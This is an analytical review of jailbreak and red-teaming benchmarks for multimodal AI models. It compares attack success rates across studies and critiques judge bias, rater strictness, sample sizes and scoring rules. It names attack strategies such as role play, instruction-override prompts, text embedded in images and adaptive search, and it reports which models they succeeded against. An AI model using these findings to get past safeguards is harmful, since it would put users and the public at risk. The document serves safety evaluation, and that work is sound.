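Using Wang and colleagues' cut-off lowers GPT-5's rate in Appen's data from 26.6% to 5.5%, which removes most of the gap between the two studies. The comparison is rough because the studies describe their score levels differently. Wang and colleagues give a 4 for "actionable harmful assistance", while Appen gives it only for significant harm with lasting consequences. Some replies that Appen's raters scored as 3 might have scored 4 in MMJailBench, so the comparable figure could be nearer 12.7%.

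Appen's cut-off also falls where its raters disagreed most. Two raters gave the same GPT-5 reply the same score only 62% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.28. Another measure, which gives credit for near misses, was much higher, at 0.93, because most disagreements were between adjacent levels, especially "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Appen's ASR depends on the distinction between those two levels.

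Differences in the prompts could explain much of the remaining gap. Appen's 726 prompts came from 26 people who wrote their own attacks, whereas Wang and colleagues built theirs from six standard templates. A model that detects a template can refuse every prompt built on it. For one of the six templates, all 2,720 prompts failed against GPT-5. Appen's prompts also included milder requests, such as one for a persuasive political message based on a misleading meme. A model might answer these in a way that a rater would find slightly harmful.

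Studies also differ in who judges the replies. Appen used people, while MMJailBench used GPT-5, which graded its own replies as well as those of other models. A model that fails to detect danger in a request might also fail to detect it in its own answer. When Wang and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements against those of human experts, the overall ASRs differed by only 0.3 percentage points. But they don't give the result for each model, and if GPT-5 were too lenient only when grading its own replies, the average over 16 models would hardly change.

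GPT-5 had a lower attack success rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in MMJailBench (2.17% versus 8.96%) but did worse than Claude in Appen's study. For leniency alone to produce the MMJailBench gap, GPT-5 as judge would have had to miss about three quarters of its own harmful replies while catching all of Claude's. That seems unlikely, given how closely its judgments matched people's overall. The different prompts more likely explain the reversal, especially since the two models are only about a point apart in Appen's data with the strict cut-off.

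### Alibaba's judge and Alibaba's model

In Ma and colleagues' image tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL came second, and the judge, Qwen3Guard, was also made by Alibaba. That is a reason for suspicion, because the two may have been trained on similar data and to the same definition of harm. Even if nobody intended it, the judge would then be more likely to miss the model's mistakes.

The results don't suggest that Qwen3Guard always favours its relative, Qwen3-VL. It also labelled the replies to text attacks, where Qwen3-VL came fourth of five. In a separate test of compliance with AI regulations, where an AI agent applied criteria written for each rule, Qwen3-VL again came second. But a small bias is still possible, and it could explain Qwen3-VL's lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the four ordinary image sets. That lead averaged 0.8 points, and roughly 17% of each model's replies counted as unsafe. If Qwen3Guard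 missed five more of every hundred unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL than from Gemini, that would create a lead of about the same size. A bias towards Qwen3-VL can't explain GPT-5.2's first place, because it would have worked against GPT-5.2.

Qwen3Guard probably wasn't given the pictures. Alibaba released it as a text classifier, and Ma and colleagues describe it as assessing the models' replies. Often the reply is enough, because it repeats what the picture shows. But if a user asks whether a guess about the people in a photograph is right and the model agrees, the text alone may not show what the model has confirmed.

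The judge did not see the pictures, which could have inflated some scores. All five models had their highest ordinary score, from 87% to 98%, on SIUO, a set that should be hard because only the combination of picture and words is dangerous. Ma and colleagues conclude that models handle this kind of risk comparatively well, but the judge may instead have missed some of the harm. People could settle the question by grading a sample of the same replies while looking at the pictures.

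### "Harmful" prompts that are not harmful

A test of whether models refuse harmful requests also needs requests that they should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at the 160 requests from the earlier jailbreak study, which its designers had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. They included questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work and how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering these questions would not break the policies under any reasonable reading.

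The same study reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political activities, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. Only one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The high success rate may therefore mostly reflect answers to acceptable questions.

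Image tests have the same problem. Ma and colleagues include, among their examples of unsafe replies to adversarial prompts, a discussion of the legal issues suggested by a satirical picture of a property deal. The reply reads like commentary, and many people would be surprised to see it listed with instructions for fraud.

Harmless prompts in a safety test penalise the models that are most willing to help. If a tenth of the prompts are harmless and the judge counts every full answer to them as a successful attack, they add 10 percentage points to the attack success rate of a model that answers them all and nothing to that of a model that refuses them all. The ranking then favours models that over-refuse, although the designers meant to measure safety.

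### How much of a gap is chance

With *n* independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error for a single ASR is about

*±1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) / n)*

The margin for a gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. In the opening section's example, the two systems had ASRs of 12% and 8% on 100 prompts each, so the gap is four points, with a margin of about eight points either way. The tester would need about 430 prompts per system to reduce the margin to four points. Sending both systems the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt can also reduce the margin, because some prompts are hard for every model.

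The number of prompts can overstate how much independent evidence there is. Wang and colleagues' 16,320 prompts were variations on only 272 goals. If we cautiously count each goal as one observation, GPT-5's 6.8-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a margin of error of about four points, so the lead is still too large to attribute to chance.

Attack success rates from small tests are imprecise. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood every prompt injection, even after 200 adaptive attempts. The other rates after 200 attempts in the same table are 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%. These are all multiples of one fourteenth, so there may have been as few as 14 test cases. If so, the true rate for Opus 4.5 could still be as high as 19%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ASR was higher with additional safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), but with 14 cases this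 would be a difference of only one case.

A larger sample makes an attack success rate more precise but doesn't correct for a biased judge. If Qwen3Guard misses some kinds of unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL, it will still miss them in a test of a million prompts.

### Do safety scores measure general capability?

Some safety scores may partly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) argues that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. On such a benchmark, a vendor can score better by releasing a more capable model, without extra work on safety.

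Poor image understanding can raise or lower a model's attack success rate. Some requests are dangerous only because of what two images show together. A model that can't understand and combine both images may give a harmful answer because it didn't notice the danger. But a model that can't read an instruction inside an image can't carry it out, which can lower the rate. Wang and colleagues found that models misunderstood 4.14% of the prompts with instructions inside images, compared with 0.37% of those with typed instructions.

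In jailbreak tests, higher capability doesn't guarantee a lower attack success rate (ASR). Wang and colleagues report that models with similar multimodal abilities had very different ASRs. Alibaba's small Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, had a much lower ASR than its commercial Qwen3-VL-Plus. A more capable model may be better at noticing a trick, but it may also follow complicated instructions better and give a more useful harmful answer when an attack succeeds. A tester can find out which effect dominates by checking how closely models' safety scores correlate with their scores on ordinary capability tests.

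### When a rough comparison is good enough

People who use these rankings might reply that they don't need exact rates, since a crude test should show a buyer whether one model is much worse than another. Chouldechova and colleagues do accept that attacks are useful for finding unknown weaknesses, and a single dangerous reply proves that a model can produce one, whatever the ASR.

The reply works for some large gaps. In Appen's data, Pixtral Large's rate is about twice GPT-5's with the loosest cut-off and about five times as high with the strictest, so the choice of cut-off doesn't change which model ranks as safer. The formula for judge error also implies that if two models are equally unsafe, the measured gap between them can't be larger than the difference between the judge's TPRs on the two models or the difference between its FPRs, whichever is greater. GPT-5.2 led Qwen3-VL by 18 points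 on Ma and colleagues' adversarial image prompts. If the two models were equally safe, Qwen3Guard's TPR or FPR would have to differ by at least 18 points between them, and the difference would have to count against Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba makes, as it does Qwen3Guard. The 62-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in Cisco's conversations is even harder to explain by judge error.

But a large gap is informative only if both models faced the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. The 58-point gap between the two jailbreaks on Llama 2 was nearly as large as Cisco's, but it may have come entirely from comparing 392 attempts with one. A gap is more convincing still if a second team finds it with other prompts and another judge, as when Cisco and FAR.AI both found Google's and xAI's models easier to attack than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

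Gaps of a few points rarely meet that standard. The order of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes between the two studies, and Qwen3-VL's lead over Gemini 3 Pro disappears when every prompt counts equally. A buyer could reasonably treat each pair as tied and choose on other grounds, such as how often the models refuse harmless requests.

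## What happened when two generations of models faced the same prompts?

Appen sent the same 726 harmful prompts to two generations of models from four vendors. In both generations, Anthropic's model resisted best, followed by OpenAI's, Alibaba's and Mistral's. Attack success rates rose for Anthropic and OpenAI and fell for the other two, changes that Appen described in February 2026 as "alignment drift". But the two increases almost disappear in a later Appen paper, which excludes the ratings of three of the twelve people who rated the newer models.

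### The prompts and the raters

Van Doren and Ford ran the first phase in 2025. Their 26 prompt writers were experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The writers devised 363 scenarios and wrote each one twice, as text alone and as text with an image, using the same attack strategy both times. Illegal activities account for 167 of the scenarios, unethical behaviour for 128 and disinformation for 68.

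Each model received every prompt once, so the four models produced 2,904 replies in each phase. Raters scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. In the first phase, 17 people gave 47,408 ratings. In the second, 12 people gave 34,848, for a total of 82,256.

Appen's ASR counts ratings above 1 rather than replies, so if five of 17 raters find a reply mildly harmful, it adds five successes and 12 failures. The table gives the rates from the appendix to Appen's February paper, with the older model first.

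| Vendor | Models | Overall ASR | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 5% to 19% | 12% to 20% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 9% to 27% | 30% to 26% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 47% to 35% | 31% to 33% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 61% to 50% | 63% to 60% |

The vendors rank in the same order in both generations, with and without images. The smallest gap is one point, between GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus on text. If the second generation's order had been random, it would have had a 1 in 24 chance of matching the first generation's.

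The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 53 points to 36, partly because Claude's rate doubled. A reader could have correctly predicted from the 2025 results which vendor's next model would resist best, but would have been far off in predicting its rate.

Counting only ratings of 4 or 5 does not change the order either. By this count, the older models' rates are 3% for Claude, 9% for GPT, 20% for Qwen and 38% for Pixtral, and Qwen Omni's 18% falls between the rates for GPT-5 and Pixtral Large.

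### What adding a picture changed

Every scenario exists in both formats, so Appen could compare text with images without changing the harmful goal. Across the four older models, text attacks succeeded slightly more often than image attacks, with an ASR of 35% against 31%, although Van Doren and Ford had expected images to make attacks more effective.

That average combines opposite results. GPT-4o was more than three times as vulnerable to text as to images, while Qwen VL Plus was much more vulnerable to images. In the second generation, the gap between formats narrowed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had nearly the same rate for both, and only Pixtral Large still had a clear gap, with a rate ten points higher for text attacks.

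GPT changed most. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, its ASR rose by 18 points with images and fell by four without them. The rise is likely because GPT-4o often refused outright when a prompt contained an image, and GPT-5 almost never does. For a typical prompt, Appen estimates that GPT-4o gave a flat refusal 83% of the time with an image and 40% without, while GPT-5 did so about 0.1% of the time or less in either format.

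This is the best-supported change in the study. The same raters scored both formats, and one of GPT-5's rates rose while the other fell. An unusually strict panel is unlikely to explain this, because it would have raised both rates.

The pairs aren't perfectly matched, though, because a text version often has to name a person or object that the image version only shows. A model that doesn't recognise the person, or has a policy against identifying people in photographs, is answering a different request in the image version.

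The kind of image also mattered. In 211 of the scenarios, the writers put harmful words beside a harmless image, and Appen estimates that a typical prompt of this kind succeeded 26% of the time. In the 89 where they wrote the words inside the image, the estimate is 18%. Wang and colleagues also found that instructions inside images were less successful on average. Differences between strategies were larger. Role play, the most common strategy, succeeded an estimated 32% of the time, compared with 7% for openly telling the model to ignore its instructions.

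### Figures that disagree with the table

The body of the February paper gives different first-phase rates from its appendix. For example, it gives 6.7% and 4.3% for GPT-4o, while the table gives 19%. The 6.7% matches an estimate from the statistical model in Van Doren and Ford and isn't an observed rate. The figures of 2.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71.5% for Pixtral 12B also match estimates from that model.

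Such an estimate describes a typical prompt, whereas the observed rate averages over all of them. If three prompts succeed 1%, 7% and 50% of the time, the middle rate is 7% but the average is about 19%. GPT-4o usually resists, so a few very effective prompts raise its observed rate above the estimate. Pixtral 12B usually fails, so a few ineffective prompts lower its observed rate below the estimate.

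The paper's written description of the changes between generations matches the table, so the table's figure is the one to use. A reader who compared the 6.7% with GPT-5's 27% would think GPT's rate had quadrupled.

There are smaller inconsistencies. The February table gives a rate of 9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the first paper gives 11%, and the published counts of ratings give 10.7%, so Claude's rate rose by between eight and nine points instead of ten. The first paper also defines the ASR as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful reply "from any model", which could not produce a separate rate for each model.

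One appendix table in the February paper seems misplaced. It compares the models in pairs and is grouped with the attack success results, but its gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 exactly matches the gap in the refusal estimates. Reading the table as attack success would make GPT-4o look far more vulnerable than GPT-5, the reverse of what the observed rates show.

### Did GPT and Claude become less safe?

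"Drift" suggests that something in the models' safety training slipped. The distribution of ratings gives a more mixed picture.

| Share of ratings | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 62.8% | 0.4% | 12.9% | 1.4% |
| Other harmless reply | 17.9% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| Mildly harmful | 4.0% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Moderately harmful | 5.8% | 7.2% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
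| Very or extremely harmful | 9.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 4.4% |

GPT's rise consists entirely of replies that raters called mildly harmful. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o at every cut-off above the lowest. Ratings of moderate harm or worse fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, and "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude's results got somewhat worse at the moderate level, from 5.7% to 8.2%, but most of its rise is also in the mild category.

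Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to give partial answers instead of hard refusals, which would produce roughly this pattern. A rater has little reason to give a flat refusal more than a 1, but a partial answer can easily earn a 2. An ASR that counts every 2 as a success would go up even as serious harm went down. The data aren't enough to confirm that this training was the cause, and Claude shows a weaker version of the pattern even though there is no evidence that Anthropic used OpenAI's method.

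Raters flagged flat refusals nearly five times as often for GPT-4o as for Claude, which also casts doubt on a popular explanation for Claude's first place. On Appen's website, Van Doren and Ford say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most resistant largely because it refused more often, and the February abstract credits refusals too. Claude's count may be lower partly because it explains itself when it declines, which makes a refusal look like an engaged reply. In the first paper, more than half of the raters' disagreements about Claude concerned whether a reply was a flat refusal or a harmless answer.

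#### The three raters

The two phases had different panels. Appen's analysis of refusals includes 29 raters, the sum of the two panels (17 and 12), so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second panel was stricter, the newer models would look worse even if they behaved the same as the older ones.

Appen's own follow-up makes this a serious possibility. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared English with Mexican Spanish in May. They had nine Spanish-speaking raters, and kept nine of the 12 English-speaking ones to match them by age and gender. The English replies appear to be the ones from the February study. Only the panel shrank, but the rates fell:

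| Model | Predecessor, 17 raters | Newer model, 12 raters | Newer model, 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 19.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 26.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen Omni | 38.6% | 33.9% | 31.2% |
| Pixtral Large | 62.4% | 54.9% | 50.5% |

With nine raters, Claude's rate rises by less than a point and GPT's falls by about a point. The four vendors are still in the same order.

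The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how strict the other three raters were. Of the 2,318 harmful ratings GPT-5 received from all 12 raters, about 1,180 came from the nine. The other three therefore gave about 1,140 harmful ratings out of 2,178, or 52%. The same calculation gives 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nine also agreed with each other more often, with pairs giving the same GPT-5 reply the same score 75% of the time, compared with 62% for pairs among all 12.

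The three may have noticed harm that the others missed, and the first panel of 17 may also have had strict members. But a rise that depends on three people's ratings is weak evidence that a model changed. Appen saved all the replies, so it could settle the question by having one panel rate a shuffled mix of old and new ones.

A stricter second panel would have raised Mistral's and Alibaba's rates too, so it can't explain why they fell. If the second panel was stricter, those rates actually fell by more than the February table shows.

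#### Successors that are not successors

For Mistral and Alibaba, the problem is the choice of models. Pixtral Large has 124 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), about ten times as many as Pixtral 12B. According to Mistral AI's launch post, *Pixtral Large* (2024), it is the second model in the company's multimodal family and builds on Mistral Large 2, a text model. It is more a larger companion to Pixtral 12B than a replacement, so its lower attack success rate (ASR) may reflect its size or its different text model rather than better safety training over time.

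According to Mistral AI's documentation page *Pixtral Large*, the company deprecated the model on 27 February 2026, the same month as Appen's second paper, and recommends Mistral Medium 3.5 instead.

Alibaba Cloud lists Qwen-VL and Qwen-Omni as separate product lines, and the VL line has a newer "Plus" model of its own, Qwen3-VL-Plus. Appen compared Qwen VL Plus, a model built for images and text, with Qwen Omni, so the five-point fall is weak evidence of whether Alibaba improved either line. The GPT and Claude pairs are much closer to successive versions of the same model.

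#### Old prompts and an unfinished calculation

Fixed prompts can also become less effective over time, because vendors can train against known attacks. Such training would lower the newer models' rates, so it can't have caused the rises for GPT and Claude, though it could have made them smaller. It might have contributed to the falls, but Mistral can't have trained Pixtral Large against these particular published prompts, because the model came out in November 2024, ten months before Van Doren and Ford published.

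Prompts about current events can age in another way. Some of Appen's disinformation prompts deal with American politics, and a rater might find the same answer more or less harmful a few months later.

Appen's statistical analysis was meant to handle some of these difficulties. It estimates how the odds of a harmful rating (harmful ratings divided by harmless ones) depend on the model and the format, while allowing for differences in prompt difficulty and rater strictness. But Appen acknowledges that the calculation did not fully converge, meaning that it stopped before reaching stable estimates. This affects the significance tests but not the observed rates, which are simple counts.

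Taken at face value, the estimates don't support an overall rise in harmful ratings for GPT. Averaged over the two formats, the estimated odds of a harmful rating were about 1.4 times as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, but the 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 2.3 includes no change. For Claude, the odds about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3.2. Most of the width of these ranges comes from the change of panel. Claude's range is probably too narrow, because the calculation also assumes that strictness follows a bell curve among raters, which is doubtful with three very strict people in a panel of 12.

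On this evidence, GPT's behaviour with images changed, but the overall rises for GPT and Claude may have come from the raters rather than the models.

### The same prompts in Mexican Spanish

Ford and colleagues tested whether a ranking based on English prompts holds in another language. Two native speakers translated all 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked the translations. The team avoided machine translation because it tends to alter idiomatic language, which role play and persuasion depend on, and because translation services may filter harmful text. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the team gave the four newer models the prompts in both languages, and the models answered in the language of the prompt. Nine native speakers per language then rated the replies, producing 52,272 ratings.

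| Model | English, text | English, images | Spanish, text | Spanish, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

In Spanish, GPT-5 catches up with Claude, at 11.2% against 11.4% overall. GPT-5 is slightly better on text and Claude slightly better with images. Qwen Omni replaces Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model, at 35.6% against 32.0%. GPT-5 and Claude remain much safer than the other two models in both languages.

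Pixtral and Qwen swap places at the bottom mainly because Pixtral's rate drops by more than 18 points. Qwen's rises by about four points, and the team couldn't distinguish Qwen's change from no change when it analyzed harm scores.

The study used different raters for each language, so the comparison between languages is hard to interpret. GPT-5's rate is seven points lower in Spanish than in English, but leaving out three English-speaking raters lowers its English rate by more than eight points. Pixtral's drop in Spanish is better supported, because leaving out the same raters lowers its English rate by only four or five points.

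Ford and colleagues argue that lenient Spanish-speaking raters can't explain the results, because uniform leniency would have lowered every model's rate and preserved the order. They are right about the order. The same nine people rated Qwen and Pixtral in Spanish, so the swap between them doesn't depend on how that panel compares with the English one. It is less clear which models behaved differently in Spanish. Perhaps Pixtral and GPT-5 were safer while Qwen and Claude stayed the same. But if the Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient, Qwen and Claude may have been less safe without their rates showing it. Bilingual raters who scored replies in both languages could distinguish between these explanations.

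More broadly, the paper claims that attacks through language and attacks through images work by separate mechanisms. Its evidence is that in Spanish, role play became less effective relative to prompts padded with distracting noise, while harmful images became more effective relative to words written inside an image. The odds of success for role play were 3.2 times those for noise-padded prompts in English and 1.5 times in Spanish, an odds ratio of 0.45 between the two languages. For harmful images, the odds were 1.4 times those for words written inside an image in English and 2.2 times in Spanish, an odds ratio of 1.58.

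So harmful images did better in Spanish relative to another kind of image attack, which doesn't show that they succeeded more often than in English. Prompts with images succeeded less often overall, 22.6% of the time in Spanish compared with 26.7% in English. The team uses the supposed gain to rule out a simpler explanation, that translated prompts are less persuasive, and argues that weak translations would have weakened all attacks equally. But a clumsy translation would do more damage to an elaborate role play than to a short caption beside a harmful picture.

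The mechanism that Ford and colleagues propose also fits poorly with their results. They suggest that safety training relies on people's feedback on English replies, so models learn to recognise manipulative wording in English but not in Spanish. If so, manipulative wording should work better in Spanish, but they found that it worked better in English. Earlier studies that they cite found that translating harmful requests into less widely used languages made attacks more successful. Spanish is among the most widely used languages online, so it may not be a good test of that idea.

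In the follow-up, Ford and colleagues report that ASRs fell between generations in three of the four model families. GPT's fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, whereas in the February paper it rose. However, the 14.7% for GPT-5 averages English and Spanish, while the 19.2% for GPT-4o is for English alone. In English, GPT's ASR fell only from 19.2% to 18.1%.

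## Why do a vendor's results rise and fall over time?

A vendor's results can change because the vendor released a different model, changed what its model should refuse, or changed the filters around it. They can also change because the tester used new attacks or scored the replies differently. A vendor's rank can change even when its own results stay the same, because competitors have released new models.

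These causes can work against each other. The security company F5 publishes a monthly leaderboard that scores models from 0 to 100 for resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini lost four points between May and June 2026 but rose from tenth place to fourth. A buyer could read these results as a decline or an improvement, but neither change shows that OpenAI altered the model.

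### A point release that lost ground

Anthropic's models appear to have become much harder to jailbreak in one release and easier again in the next. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its minor update, Fable 5.1. The attacker, an open model without safety training, tried 7,826 harmful requests.

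All three models faced two kinds of attack. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrote each request once, without seeing a reply. In adaptive search, it tried several versions and used the target model's replies to decide which to develop. Five AI judges, none from Anthropic, then reviewed every apparent success, and an attempt counted as successful only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

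The overall ASR fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. The table breaks this down by category, using Franco's counts for both kinds of attack.

| Category of request | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and fraud | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Hate, harassment and bias | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
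| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Physical harm | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Disinformation and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Fable 5.1 kept most of the improvement in cybersecurity and privacy, and all of it in child safety. It did worse than both older models in the other seven categories. Results varied even more on narrower topics. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 45.6% of the time when the request involved psychological manipulation, while Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and Fable 5 on misinformation (21.7%).

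About two thirds of the additional successes against Fable 5.1 came from one-shot persuasion, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. The success rate of adaptive search rose from 5.02% to 8.75%.

Some of this rise may be due to the attacker. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacking model, because the first was no longer the strongest available. Nobody has rerun Fable 5 against the new attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help everywhere, yet adaptive search's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This drop is good evidence that Anthropic changed something, but weaker evidence about the size of the rise in persuasion. A one-shot attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, so a better writer would help most there.

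The evidence for the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is stronger, because both models faced the same attacker. Franco considers the direction of the later change defensible but its exact size uncertain, which seems right. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which the study doesn't cover.

### When a model answers more often

Part of the difference between these releases comes from how often they replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of the attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated the success rates among only the attempts that got a reply.

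| Attempts that drew a reply | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When only replies are counted, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against adaptive search almost disappears, so most of that advantage came from not replying. Against persuasion, Fable 5's replies were still better than Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5.1's were much worse. The comparison is imperfect because the three models replied to different prompts.

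Franco treats the empty replies as refusals, but Anthropic's filters may have caused some of them. The change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore combine a new model, a less cautious refusal policy and looser filters. That combination would also fit Fable 5.1's lower refusal rate in *GlobeBench*.

An earlier Claude release may also have become more vulnerable because it refused less. CalypsoAI (2025), the company that started the leaderboard before F5 bought it, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 94 and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 88. Anthropic had tuned the newer model to refuse fewer harmless requests, and CalypsoAI suggested that this might have introduced slight vulnerabilities. However, CalypsoAI did not separate the effect of the tuning from the effects of other changes between the two models.

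### New filters under an old name

A vendor can also change a model's filters without renaming the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department restricted access to it because Amazon researchers had found a way to make it write code that exploited a software vulnerability. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone and restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. According to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of Anthropic's tests, but it also flagged some legitimate coding requests.

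Anthropic had therefore sold two systems with different protections under the name "Fable 5". F5 Labs noted in its August 2026 commentary that F5's score of 98.01 that month was for the later system. FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks also seems to apply to the later system, because FAR.AI tested between late June and mid-July, and the model was unavailable until 1 July.

Anthropic announced that change, but testers often have to guess what changed. F5 Labs reported in April 2026 that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini had risen about 30 points in two months, from the low-to-mid 50s in February to the mid-to-high 80s. F5 thinks OpenAI probably updated its classifiers and other guardrails instead of retraining the models, and calls the rise a sustained improvement.

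That description doesn't fit F5's earlier results. In January, GPT-5 had scored 81.98 and GPT-5 Mini 85.80, so most of the rise was a recovery from a sudden drop. New attacks probably didn't cause the drop, because GPT-5.2's score moved by only 1.6 points between February and May. Either a temporary change in OpenAI's filters or a fault in F5's February test would explain it. F5's website doesn't show which is right, because the February table there is a copy of April's.

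xAI's results are just as hard to explain. Grok 3 had scored 17.94, and Grok 4.20 scored 89.61 in April. F5 couldn't tell whether xAI had improved the model or only its system prompt, which the company had previously changed without documenting it. The version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning then fell to 68.64 in May and 51.95 in June.

### Did adding vision weaken Gemma 3?

Open-weight models avoid this problem, because a tester can download a fixed copy and run it without the vendor's filters. Subhadip Mitra did this with four generations of Google's Gemma in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*. Gemma 1 and 2 accept only text, while Gemma 3 and 4 also accept images.

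Mitra used a search modelled on evolution. It started from 400 harmful requests, combined and altered attack prompts over 200 rounds, and kept the most successful prompt of each type. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, and an AI judge decided which replies were harmful.

| Model | Parameters | Accepts images | ASR, plain requests | ASR after the search | Non-refusals after the search |
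|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | No | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | No | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | Yes | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Yes | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable by every measure. Its lowest result in any of the three runs (32.9%) was above Gemma 2's highest (30.6%) and far above Gemma 4's (14.8%). But three runs per model are very few. When two models are compared, their six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those put all the higher results in one group. Chance alone would therefore separate the models completely one time in ten, and Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

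Mitra guesses that adding vision was to blame. Google had to change the model's architecture substantially to do it, which may have disrupted what the model had learned about text from earlier safety training. This is plausible and resembles the finding from other open models that refusals learned on text work less well on images. But the attacks here were text, so adding vision would have to have weakened the existing text defences, not just left images poorly defended.

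Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest ASR, so vision doesn't have to make a model less safe. Google may also have changed the training data or the method of safety training for Gemma 3, and Mitra could not rule out either. A more capable model may also give an attacker more to exploit. The results by topic give the vision theory little support. From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the ASR rose from 47% to 83% for cybercrime and from 17% to 80% for misinformation, but it fell for copyright and illegal activities. Changes in the training data for particular topics could produce that pattern at least as easily as a general disruption could. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to add only vision to a text model and attack the model before and after the change.

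None of this can be carried over to Gemini, Google's commercial line, which has its own training and runs behind filters.

### The same replies, scored differently

In November 2026, Mitra stopped counting non-refusals as successes and rescored the Gemma results. Gemma 3's success rate fell from 68.7% to 33.7%. The other three models' rates also fell, but the ranking stayed the same. A reader who compared the old and new figures would have seen a large improvement in a model that hadn't changed. The new labels are also uncertain. When a larger AI model checked 46 replies that the judge had called harmful, it agreed on 34.

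In the study of Claude models, the scoring rule changes the models' order as well as their rates. Franco kept all five judges' verdicts, so the results can be compared under stricter and looser rules.

| Judges who must call a reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
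| At least 4 (Franco's rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

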